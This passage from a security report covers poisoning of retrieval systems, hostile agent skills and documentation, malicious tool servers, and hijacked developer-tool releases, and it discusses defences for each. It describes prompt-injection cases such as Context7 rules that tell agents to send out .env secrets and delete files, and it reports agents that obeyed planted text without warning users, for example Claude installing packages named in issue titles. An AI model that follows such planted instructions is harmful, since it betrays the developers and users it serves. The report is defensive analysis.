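|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

The attack succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time across eight models. Its success rate stayed at 94% or more in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The size of a collection matters little because a poisoned text has to outrank only the few texts closest to the question. The attack worked less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against agents that could search several times before answering.

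In these tests, the attacker could not read the collection, query the model or find out which embedding model the system used. Knowing the embedding model made little difference, because the poisoned text included a copy of the question, which is about as similar to the question as any text can be. Both parts of the text mattered. On Natural Questions, the question alone produced the false answer 3% of the time and the passage alone 69%.

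The set-up favoured the attacker because the system retrieved five texts and the attacker had inserted five, so the model usually saw only poisoned texts. When the system retrieved 50 texts, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the retrieved texts include more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer. Its own attack, CorruptRAG, needs just one poisoned text per question, which presents the correct answer as outdated.

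### Tests closer to real systems

Many early tests also left out parts of a normal retrieval system. *Confundo* (2026) points out that these tests often used documents so short that splitting them made no difference. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026), Nie, Li and colleagues measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the question remained in its best-matching chunk. With the smallest chunks tested, the median was 32% for PoisonedRAG and 81% for their own attack, which makes each passage complete enough to work alone. The original PoisonedRAG texts would fit whole into a typical chunk, so splitting mainly hinders attackers who need longer documents.

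Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. This is slower than comparing vectors, so systems rerank only the best candidates, perhaps a hundred. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers on ordinary, harmless text. They also added the question to every candidate, so that a poisoned text gained no advantage by containing the question. With the small model Llama3-8B, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to between 32% and 35%.

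The researchers then adapted the attack by telling a language model to state the false answer immediately, write like an encyclopedia, add plausible context and stay on topic. These rules alone brought the success rate back to 63%. Changing about five characters per text to improve its reranker score raised the rate to 72.2%, although this required access to the reranker or a similar one. With only one such text, the attack still succeeded 58.6% of the time.

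Hybrid search, which combines vector similarity with keyword matching, also blocked an attack in one test until the attack was adapted to it. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested an attack that needs two planted documents to reach the model together. Both documents reached the model in 38% of 50 attempts with vector search and in none with hybrid search. When the attack was adapted to target both kinds of search, it worked in 20 to 44% of attempts, depending on how the system weighted them.

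Thornton also gave poisoned documents directly to five models, in 15 scenarios each. The attack succeeded in 46.7% of scenarios with GPT-5.3, the most resistant model, and in 93.3% with Llama 4. These rates may be too high, because the test looked for text that matched the planted instructions. A separate model judged only 6.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to be safety violations, so some of the attacks counted as successful may have been harmless.

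### Hostile documentation for coding agents

A coding agent that reads a poisoned document can do more than give a wrong answer. Context7, a service run by Upstash, gives agents current documentation for software libraries through a tool server, a program that provides functions for agents to call. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that the server had more than 8 million npm downloads.

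The service let a library's maintainer add "Custom Rules", instructions to help agents use the documentation. The security company Noma found that Context7 passed these on exactly as submitted. An attacker could register a library, write malicious rules and wait for a developer's agent to ask about it. In Noma's demonstration, the rules instructed the agent to find `.env` files, which often contain passwords and access keys, and send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled. They then instructed it to delete local files as a supposed clean-up.

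Noma disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026, and Upstash released a fix five days later. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The flaw received a CVE number in August. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) lists versions of Context7 up to 2.1.2 as affected and gives the security company VulnCheck's severity score of 6.4 out of 10, which is medium. A vulnerability scanner can find those versions, but it could not have found a malicious rule in Context7's online registry. Pinning the tool server would not have kept the rule out either, because the server fetched its content with each request.

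Another documentation service, Context Hub, accepts contributions as pull requests on GitHub. Mickey Shmueli tested it with documentation that told agents to add a fake package to a project. *ImportSnare* (2025) had described this kind of attack the year before, combining a malicious package on a public registry with poisoned manuals that recommend it. Unlike slopsquatters, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a model to hallucinate the right package name, because the poisoned document supplies it.

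LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* reports that Anthropic's small Haiku model added the fake package in every run and never warned the developer. The larger Sonnet added it in 53% of runs, while Opus reliably avoided it, according to daily.dev. But in tests with documentation for the payment service Stripe, the attack got Opus to alter CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, 38% of the time. If a developer commits that file, colleagues' agents will follow the poisoned advice too. These were isolated tests and harmed nobody. Beauceron Security's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester* notes that Shmueli also develops LAP, an alternative to Context Hub. Shmueli therefore has an interest in the result.

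### Controlling what enters the index

The shop can prevent most of these attacks by limiting who may add documents. Its assistant could answer questions about returns only from pages that staff maintain, and customers' tickets could go in a separate index for employees. Public sources can't offer that protection. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

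For documentation services, the equivalent is a list of approved libraries. Upstash lets teams accept only the repositories or organisations they name, or any repository with more than 1,000 stars. The list is safer, because attackers can buy or fake stars. Context7 also ranks libraries by a trust score, which depends on signs such as an account's age, stars and followers, according to Shannon's *Quality and Safety in Context7*. Noma warned that attackers can manipulate such signals. A library can even get a "verified" mark because its owner has claimed it, so an attacker could get one by submitting and claiming their own repository.

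A record of each chunk's source, author and date helps after an attack. If the shop finds one poisoned ticket, it can delete everything else from the same account. The record can't show whether a statement is true, and an authorised employee may still enter the wrong return period.

The shop can also freeze its index, much as a lock file freezes packages. It builds the index from a fixed set of documents, gives it a version number, and runs a list of test questions against it before customers use it. If the answer about kettles changes from thirty days to ten years, the staff can find out why, and the old version is still available. The version also has to cover the embedding model, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

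Freezing documents delays corrections, and a company can't freeze the live web or someone else's service. Context7 keeps only a library's newest documentation by default, so a company that has pinned an older version may get instructions for a version it doesn't use.

Hashes show whether a document in a frozen index has changed, but not whether it is safe. Correcting a comma and changing "30 days" to "300 days" both produce a new hash, and the hashes don't show which change matters. If a document was already poisoned when the shop first indexed it, its hash will match at every later check because the hostile text hasn't changed.

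### Comparing and filtering documents

Some systems look for agreement among the retrieved texts. RobustRAG has the model answer from each text separately and then combines the answers. TrustRAG looks for suspicious groups of similar texts and tries to resolve contradictions. Against the adapted attack by Yang and colleagues, RobustRAG lowered the success rate only from 72.2% to 69.2%, and TrustRAG lowered it to 48%. Both systems took five to seven times as long to answer.

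On average, about four of the five retrieved texts in that test were poisoned, so a majority vote would favour the attacker. Counting independent sources would be better than counting texts, since one person can easily write five texts but may struggle to get them onto five unrelated sites. This doesn't help with the shop's returns policy, which has only one legitimate source, so the shop should rank that page above everything else.

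Filters for poisoned documents may work less well than their published results suggest. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 evaluations of such defences. At least eight used poisoned texts that contained the target question word for word, which gives a filter an easy clue. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from PoisonedRAG's texts, the system still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how often the filter, as used, blocked harmless documents.

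Upstash now scans submissions for prompt injections in two stages. The scans are worthwhile, but a page that recommends a malicious package in ordinary language may contain nothing that looks like an injection.

### Limiting what happens after reading

Some hostile text will get through, so the agent's permissions matter. Qi and colleagues recommend giving agents only the permissions they need, narrowly limited credentials and an isolated environment. Noma's demonstration depended on an agent that could read secret files, send data out and delete files. An agent working on a copy of the project without the `.env` files would have had no keys to send, and the developer could have restored anything it deleted. Restricting network access also helps, but an attacker can still receive data through a code-sharing site if the agent may upload to any repository there.

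Limiting an assistant's permissions does not help when the answer itself causes the harm. An assistant that can only write text can still tell a customer that he has ten years to return a kettle. For a fact as important as the return period, the shop can have ordinary code look it up in a database and insert it into the reply.

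## Agent skills, plugins and tool servers

A model is supposed to follow the text of an agent skill, whereas someone who poisons a document has to get the model to obey text that it should only use as information.

### What the add-ons contain

A skill is a folder of files. The main one, SKILL.md, explains in ordinary language when to use the skill and how. The folder may also hold scripts, a list of the packages they need, and an install script. The shop's refund skill might include this line:

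```
python3 scripts/refund.py --order <order number>
```

When a customer asks for their money back, the assistant matches the request to the skill. It copies the order number from the customer's message into the command and runs it, and whatever the script prints becomes part of the model's input. With an ordinary package, a developer writes the call to the code once and tests it, but here the model writes a new call each time, partly from text that a stranger supplied.

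A tool server can let an agent fetch documentation, as Context7's does, send an email or look up an order. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual standard, the server describes each function and its inputs, and the agent calls a function by giving its name and input values. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, notes that the description doesn't cover what the server itself can access. A server described as searching files could also run system commands.

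Some tool servers are packages that run on the user's machine, so the user can pin them to a version. Others run on the supplier's machines, and the user has only an address. The supplier can change what these servers return without a commit or a review, as Red Hat (2026) points out.

A plugin bundles skills and tool-server settings so that people can install them together. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and Cursor's maker Anysphere published a common plugin format in August 2026.

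### Text that works like code

A skill's documentation is part of the program, so a mistake in it can change what the skill does, unlike a mistake in a package's documentation. More than half of the skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, contain no code, so a scanner that looks for dangerous functions has nothing to examine. The agent can still do harm if it uses its own tools to follow the text.

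Many skills tell the agent to install something first. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 910 skills on ClawHub have a risky install command in SKILL.md, such as one that downloads a script and immediately runs it. Only about 40 have one in their install script. Agents don't normally run the install script on their own, but they read SKILL.md every time they use the skill and may run the commands in it.

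Vaughan reports a test in which 2,826 hostile skill files succeeded about 96% of the time against Google's Gemini CLI and 72 to 74% against Qwen Code. Other agents may be less vulnerable. But Red Hat considers SKILL.md the only part of a plugin with no automated defence.

### Accidental flaws on ClawHub

ClawHub hosts skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. Li and colleagues downloaded all 48,682 skills in March 2026 to look for accidental security flaws. They assumed an attacker who can't change the skill but can plant instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Automatic tools flagged suspicious skills, and the researchers reviewed more than 3,400 cases by hand. They then ran samples to see which flaws an attacker could reach.

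Most skills declare no dependencies. Of the 3,128 whose dependencies the scanner could match to exact versions, 1,555 (49.6%) relied on a version with a known vulnerability. In 78.3% of these, at least one vulnerability had been public before the author published the skill. In ordinary npm packages, by contrast, most vulnerabilities become public after a developer has chosen the version.

Authors had pinned only 22.8% of the flagged versions. The rest were transitive dependencies or packages listed without a version, for which the scanner picked one. Counting only versions that authors had pinned lowers the share from 78.3% to 57.1%, which is still high.

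In Python, 85.8% of the vulnerable exact versions came from five skill authors who had published a list of everything installed on their computers as a skill's requirements. One of them had copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills. Pinning made these skills less safe, because it fixed them to old versions that nobody had deliberately chosen. Six months later, 55% of the affected skills had a new release, but authors had removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases.

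Few of these vulnerabilities matter to an attacker, though. Only 24% were in packages that the skill loads when it runs, and many of the others were in packages it never uses. The researchers found that input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%). Fifteen of those 47 were open to a leak that occurs only if the user keeps passwords in a certain file.

Flaws in the skills' own scripts were much easier to exploit than vulnerable dependencies. The researchers confirmed that 315 skills could run input from the agent as a command or program code. In an isolated test environment, they exploited 21 of the 22 such flaws they tried, but none of 14 vulnerable dependencies. They had chosen these cases to cover different types of flaw and supplied the hostile input directly. The tests therefore show that the flaws can be exploited once hostile input reaches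 them, but not how often an agent would pass it on.

To find that out, the researchers had an agent run 200 of the skills that the code scanner had flagged. The agent executed the planted command in 97 of them, but usually before the skill had started. Suppose a customer gives the order number as `4471$(date)`. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, first runs whatever is inside `$( )` and inserts the result. An attacker would replace `date` with a harmful command. In 56 of the 97 cases, the skill's own code had no flaw of the kind the researchers were looking for.

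The planted command ran in 92 of the 97 skills with a shell, but in 10 when the researchers ran them again without one, passing the values straight to the script. This one change to the agent therefore prevented far more attacks than repairing the skills would have. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so the rates may not apply to current products, but any agent that pastes outside text into a shell command has the same weakness.

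### What an alert is worth

A dependency scanner would have flagged 1,555 skills to find 47 with a reachable vulnerability, or about 33 for each real problem. The code scanner flagged 848 skills to find 315 with real problems, or fewer than three for each. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that registries deal with flaws in the skills' own code first and ignore packages that a skill never loads. Ranking skills by their number of known vulnerabilities would put those with copied package lists at the top, although most of these skills are harmless in this respect.

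The low 3.0% figure applies only to accidental flaws and to attackers who control nothing but text. If someone takes over a package, as happened to LiteLLM, malware in it can run as soon as a program loads the package, whichever functions the skill uses.

### Malicious skills

In early 2026 the security company Koi audited the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, with help from an OpenClaw assistant. Koi found 341 malicious skills and linked 335 of them to a single campaign, which it called ClawHavoc (The Hacker News, 2026).

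The skills had names such as "solana-wallet-tracker" and "youtube-summarize-pro", and their instructions told users to install a prerequisite first. According to SC Media, Windows users got a password-protected archive containing a keylogger, which records what a person types. Mac users got a command that fetched a script from a code-sharing site, and the script installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords. A scan of the skill's files would have found only a paragraph of instructions and a link, because the files didn't contain the malware.

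Another security company, Antiy, later counted 1,184 malicious packages and tied them to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The 12 accounts may belong to far fewer people. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub.

The counts differ partly because the registry was growing fast. Bhardwaj reports that Koi's total had reached 824 by mid-February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. Malicious skills thus fell from about 12% of the registry to under 8% in two weeks, even as their number more than doubled. Bhardwaj also reports that Antiy's figure covers all skills in the registry's history, not just those online at the time. A separate scan of 98,380 skills on several platforms confirmed only 157 as malicious, so ClawHub was an unusually bad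 case in its first weeks.

### The postmark-mcp server

Companies use Postmark to send emails from their software. In September 2025 a developer with 31 other packages on npm uploaded a tool server called postmark-mcp, copied from Postmark's public code. Postmark had not published its server on npm and was not involved with the package.

The first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's own server. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the hostile version to 17 September. If both are right, the developer spent two days building trust, although Koi, which discovered the hidden copying, says people had trusted the tool for months.

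The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were using the server and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but the package had only 1,643 downloads. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but copies already installed kept forwarding emails.

Anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe. The agent could not have detected the theft, because each email appeared to go out normally.

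### Plugin4Shell

Plugin marketplaces try to prevent this kind of hostile update by pinning. When a reviewer approves a plugin, the marketplace records the hash of the approved commit. The user's agent then downloads the plugin's repository and tells Git to check out that commit.

In September 2026 three researchers showed that the four most widely used coding agents didn't check what Git gave them. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* describes how the owner of a plugin's repository can create a branch named after the approved commit hash, put different code in it and make it the default branch. Git then finds both a commit and a branch matching that name, and uses the branch. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the approved version. Gemini CLI requested the commit slightly differently, so there the attacker had to name the branch FETCH_HEAD.

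Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, notes that one extra line fixes the problem. In a shell script, it could look like this:

```
git checkout "$PIN"
test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PIN" || exit 1
```

The second line gets the hash of the code that Git delivered and stops if it doesn't match the pinned hash. A hash protects users only if some program makes this comparison.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could wait for the marketplace to approve a harmless update, then create the branch and reach existing users without those users doing anything. The table shows how the four companies had responded by late September. It is based on AIR Security's account and on Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared that account with the companies' own pages.

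| Agent | Fixed version | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 (June) | The release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a check of plugin hashes |
| GitHub Copilot | none reported | GitHub points out that it blocks such branch names |
| Gemini CLI | none planned | Google is retiring the product |

GitHub's answer is partly right. As Sakis (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*, GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the trick worked only for plugins hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own server. But Copilot also allows those sources, and the block doesn't cover the FETCH_HEAD version of the trick. The attacker also needs control of the plugin's repository. AIR Security, which sells its own plugin marketplace, says in its headline that the flaw affected millions of agents, but far fewer can have had a plugin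 that an attacker could replace this way. As of September, nobody had reported a real attack.

Taking over a repository isn't necessarily hard. AIR Security says that in an earlier test it gained control of the repositories behind 925 skills used by 134,000 agents.

### Reviewing and signing skills

After ClawHavoc, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) also mentions a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Both measures should catch copies of known malware, but Bhardwaj cites research in which VirusTotal missed most of the malicious tools a language model had written to attack agents.

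A language model can review the text as well as the code, though it may follow instructions in the text it is reviewing. When Li and colleagues tested one on the 848 skills with suspected code flaws, it found 90.5% of the skills that were actually flawed, but 40% of the skills it reported were false alarms. Given more of the code around each suspected flaw, it raised fewer false alarms but missed over a third of the flawed skills.

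The author can also change what a skill downloads after the review, as with the fake Privacy Filter model. Correcting one skill leaves its copies unchanged, and about a fifth of the groups of near-identical skills on ClawHub include copies by different authors. The invented package name react-codeshift spread between repositories through copying.

Signatures would have helped in some of these cases. If marketplaces signed the files they had reviewed and agents checked the signature after downloading, the swap in Plugin4Shell would fail. A signature from the publisher is less useful, because the ClawHavoc accounts and the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed their own uploads. A user who insisted on Postmark's signature would have rejected the fake, but there was no official npm package to install instead. For a remote tool server, a signature on the plugin covers only the server's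 address.

### Permissions for each skill

Installing a malicious skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity, as Unit 42 puts it, because nothing separates the skill from the agent's own access to files, commands and accounts. On a phone, by contrast, a torch app can't read messages unless the user allows it. If the refund skill could reach only the order database, a flaw in its script would expose much less. Such limits matter because many vulnerable skills already contain what an attacker needs to steal credentials. Of 264 skills with an exploitable flaw that Li and colleagues examined, 46% read a password or key and used the network in the same code.

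Such limits are easiest to apply to scripts, which can run in their own sandbox, and harder to apply to instructions. If SKILL.md tells the agent to open a file, the agent opens it with its own permissions, and the system treats this the same as a request from the user. To limit instructions, the system would have to reduce the agent's permissions whenever it loads a skill, and the agent may be using several skills at once.

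Permissions also don't stop a tool from misusing the access it needs. An email server must be able to send email, and postmark-mcp abused that access by adding a hidden recipient. Blocking every network address except Postmark's would not have helped, because the copy went out as part of the same email. The user would have needed a limit on who could receive mail.

### Formal analysis

Bhardwaj developed SkillFortify to prove that a skill stays within its declared permissions. It uses abstract interpretation, which analyzes a program without running it by tracking a simplified description of its values that covers every possible run. For each resource, such as files or the network, SkillFortify determines whether the skill could have no access, read access, write access or administrative access. If the refund skill declares that it only reads orders but its script could also delete them,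 the tool should reject it. Bhardwaj proves that an approved skill cannot exceed its declared permissions, as long as the real system behaves like the mathematical model.

On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 96.15%. These figures imply it missed 20 of the malicious skills. The proof doesn't rule out such misses, because a skill can do harm with permissions it declares, as postmark-mcp could have.

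The benchmark also gives little evidence that the more advanced analysis helps. Bhardwaj reports that tracing how information flows through a skill detected nothing that a search for known patterns had missed. The malicious examples came largely from known attacks, which favours pattern matching, so skills written to avoid those patterns would be a better test.

For a small skill, reading may be more practical than proof. The shop's refund skill is a page of text and a short script, so a developer can check all of it in a few minutes. The shop can then keep a copy in its own repository, with any packages the skill needs, and delete the instructions that fetch anything else. The shop then has to watch for security fixes itself, as with any pinned dependency.

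## Hijacked releases of developer tools: Nx, Cline and the Claude Code extension

The shop's developers can read a refund skill in a few minutes, but the coding agent that loads it and the editor and build tools around it are large, frequently updated programs that they can't read so quickly. These tools also run with the developer's own permissions. Between August 2025 and October 2026, attackers distributed unauthorised versions of three such tools to users: the build tool Nx, the coding agent Cline, and the editor extension for Anthropic's Claude Code.

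### How a pull request title exposed Nx's publishing token

Nx works out which parts of a JavaScript project to compile and test again after a change, and it has about six million installs a week. On 21 August 2025 its maintainers added a workflow, an automated job on GitHub's servers, to check the titles of pull requests. The workflow copied each title into a shell command, so the shell would run any command inside the title. Anyone with a GitHub account can write a pull request title.

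GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets from workflows started by an outsider's pull request. Nx's workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which grants the permissions of the repository receiving the change. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, that two more settings made the attack possible. The repository gave every workflow both read and write access, an old default that GitHub changed in February 2023 only for new repositories. Nx also let its staff start the publishing workflow on demand, so a program could start it too.

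The attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title. The commands took the workflow's GitHub token, created a branch in which a malicious script replaced one of Nx's own, and started the publishing workflow on that branch. The script sent Nx's npm token to the attacker, who then deleted the branches and the records of the runs. Nx required a review before merging any pull request, but this didn't prevent the attack because it didn't require a merge.

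The maintainers had noticed the flaw and removed the workflow from the main branch almost immediately. An outdated branch still contained it, so the attacker opened the pull request against that branch.

Snyk estimated that an AI tool wrote the flawed contribution. Strumpflohner's account doesn't mention this. People made this mistake with shell commands long before AI tools could write code.

### Malware that used the victims' AI tools

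On 26 August the attacker used the token to publish 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages. Their install script worked on Linux and macOS. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), it searched for cryptocurrency wallets, files of passwords and server login keys, and collected GitHub and npm tokens. It also used AI command-line tools already on the machine, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, to help with the search. BeyondMachines calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools for reconnaissance and theft.

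An AI command-line tool can take text requests from a program as easily as from a person, and it reads files with the permissions of the logged-in user. This may appeal to attackers because they can describe what to look for in a sentence, whereas ordinary code needs a list of locations and file names. But the AI tools gave this attacker no additional access, because the install script already had the same permissions.

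It is unclear how often the tools complied. Strumpflohner writes only that the malware "attempted to use" them. The nearest figures come from a different attack, described in *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding an agent instruction file, disguised as engineering guidelines, in a customer's Downloads folder. It contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to change its settings and install a malicious package. In isolated tests, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts, though it follows such a file only in a folder the user has trusted. With a similar file, Claude Code changed its settings in about half the tests. A plain request to find wallets and passwords might be refused more often.

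The Nx malware posted what it found in a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. It also changed the victim's settings so that opening a new terminal would shut down the computer. In a second phase, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, as McCarty reports in *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

Nx says the packages were available for four hours, while BeyondMachines says about five hours and 20 minutes. Estimates of the theft are rough. BeyondMachines reports thousands of exposed credentials, and McCarty reports thousands of affected developers. McCarty's larger figure, over 15 million weekly downloads, is a measure of the packages' normal popularity.

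Nx could tell that the packages had not come from its pipeline because they lacked the provenance attestation that the pipeline adds. npm still installed them because it doesn't require an attestation. The attack on Nx was one of three large attacks in late summer and autumn that year. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 npm packages compromised across the three.

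### Cline's AI triage bot

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had passed five million installs by early 2026. It is best known as an editor extension but is also available on npm as a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow that had Claude read each new GitHub issue (a bug report or request) and write a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow by opening an issue. Claude could run shell commands, and the workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions.

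An attacker could therefore write a title that told Claude to install a package before continuing. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan reports that Claude obeyed every time he tested this on a copy of the repository. The package's install script ran during installation, so Claude had no chance to look at the code first.

The triage workflow could only read the repository and write to issues, and it held no publishing credentials. But it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. Build systems cache downloaded dependencies so they don't have to fetch them again for each build. On GitHub, any workflow on the main branch can add to the cache, even if its developers never set up caching.

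Khan worked out how to get from one workflow to the other:

1. Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, so the attacker fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest. Until November 2025 it did this only once a day, but now it does so at once.
2. The attacker adds malicious files under the names that the nightly workflow will ask for.
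3. At about 2 am UTC the nightly workflow loads those files, and the attacker's code runs beside the publishing tokens.

The nightly workflow identified its cached dependencies by a hash of the lock file. As with Plugin4Shell, the hash served only as a label, because the cache did not check that the files matched the lock file.

Cline's tokens for nightly releases could also be used to publish normal releases. Microsoft's extension marketplace and Open VSX, an open alternative to it, tie a token to the publisher, so a token for the nightly extension could also be used to publish the main one. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

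### Why the token still worked eight days after the disclosure

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the AI workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It replaced the marketplace tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, according to its *Post-mortem*. Its staff then checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

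On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token. But one token still worked, and at 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that someone exploited the same flaw eight days after the disclosure. But the thief almost certainly took the token earlier, because the vulnerable workflow was gone half an hour after Khan published. Khan had also noticed odd failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, which a poisoned cache can cause. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that the exact method of the theft has not been publicly confirmed, so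 the issue title is a likely but unproven entry point.

An attack was still possible on 17 February because the replacement had failed. Neither Cline nor Khan explains why the thief waited until that day. As with LiteLLM's master key, Cline had decided to revoke a credential and believed it had done so.

Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. Its program file was identical to the previous release's, and the only addition was an install script that installed OpenClaw, the AI assistant that uses skills from ClawHub. The release had about 4,000 downloads. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts each download as a machine, but the real number was probably lower, as with LiteLLM's download counts.

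Cline calls the addition harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That is a fair description of what happened, but users had not agreed to install a second agent that can act on their computers, and the thief could have used the same token to publish a password stealer. The editor extension was unaffected because Cline had replaced the right tokens for it. If Cline had missed one of those instead, a malicious update could have reached far more people, many of whom receive updates automatically.

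### The tampered Claude Code extension

Cursor, an editor derived from Microsoft's VS Code, has its own extension marketplace, which caches extensions from Open VSX. On 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, the marketplace delivered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. At most 5,000 users received it, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. Many of them may have received it without doing anything, because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default.

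The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, the user's name and email address, and the names of environment variables, though not their values. It also tried to set up permanent remote access. This failed on most machines because turning on the login service requires administrator rights, which the extension didn't have. Removing or updating the extension did not clean the machine, because the attacker's key and the programs that kept retrying stayed behind.

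Early reports differed on where the extension had come from. Phorion, the security company that found the backdoor, first named Open VSX, then corrected this to Cursor's marketplace the next day. Cursor later confirmed that Open VSX never had the malware. Microsoft found that the malicious versions had not appeared on its own marketplace or on npm either, according to *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* (Heaton, 2026).

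The reports also listed different versions. Cursor's first notice and the early news articles named only 2.1.313. The correction of 30 October, which also appears in Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, lists the Windows and macOS builds of both 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. Phorion also found code for Linux, but this doesn't contradict Cursor's list, since the malicious code can include Linux parts even if nobody received it on Linux.

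Some commentators concluded that attackers had hacked Anthropic, because the extension appeared under its verified name. An Anthropic engineer denied that anyone had broken into the company's systems or its employees' laptops, and said someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace. Two weeks later, Cursor reported that the attacker had put the files directly into the marketplace's cache, which did not require access to Anthropic's account.

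### A key at Fireworks and passwords in agent records

The attack began at Fireworks, the model host through which Cursor had licensed Kimi. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, Fireworks exposed a key that Cursor had given it. The key gave read-only access to a storage area with records of coding agents at work. Most of the records were from 2025, and Cursor was allowed to train models on them.

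A coding agent's record can contain whatever the agent read or typed, including passwords. Cursor had removed most of the passwords but missed some. The attacker used those to get into several online services that Cursor's staff use, found more credentials there, and used one of them to change the marketplace's cache. Cursor doesn't explain how credentials from coding sessions gave access to its own tools. Its employees may have been among the users whose sessions it stored.

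Fireworks had two break-ins in October, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The company discovered one on 6 October. In the other, attackers reached its development machines through a cloud provider on 24 October. Cursor does not say in its account which break-in exposed the key.

A developer who installed the extension depended on Anthropic to write it and on Cursor to deliver it, but would have had little reason to think of Fireworks. A bill of materials for the extension would not have listed Fireworks, because Fireworks supplied none of the code.

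### Three routes to a release

| | Nx | Cline | Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | pull request title that a shell ran | probably an issue title that an AI bot obeyed | a supplier's storage key |
| What that access allowed | writing to the repository | reading the repository and writing to issues | reading agent records |
| What led to publication | token from the publishing workflow | shared cache, then an unrevoked token | passwords in agent records and internal tools |
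| Time available | 4 hours, by Nx's count | about 8 hours | about 11 hours |

The attackers who targeted Cline and Cursor started with narrow permissions and still managed to publish. The person who set up Cline's bot could have checked its GitHub permissions and found nothing alarming. The bot was dangerous because of what it shared with other workflows, and Cursor's read-only key because the files it could read contained passwords.

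All three releases were taken down within half a day, so waiting a day before installing new versions would have avoided them, as it would have with LiteLLM. Heaton prefers such a wait to a list of approved extensions, because a company that had approved Claude Code would have received the tampered update anyway. A signature from Anthropic would also have helped if Cursor's editor had required one. Comparing the cached file with Open VSX would have helped too, because Open VSX had either a different file under that version number or none.

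### Short-lived publishing credentials

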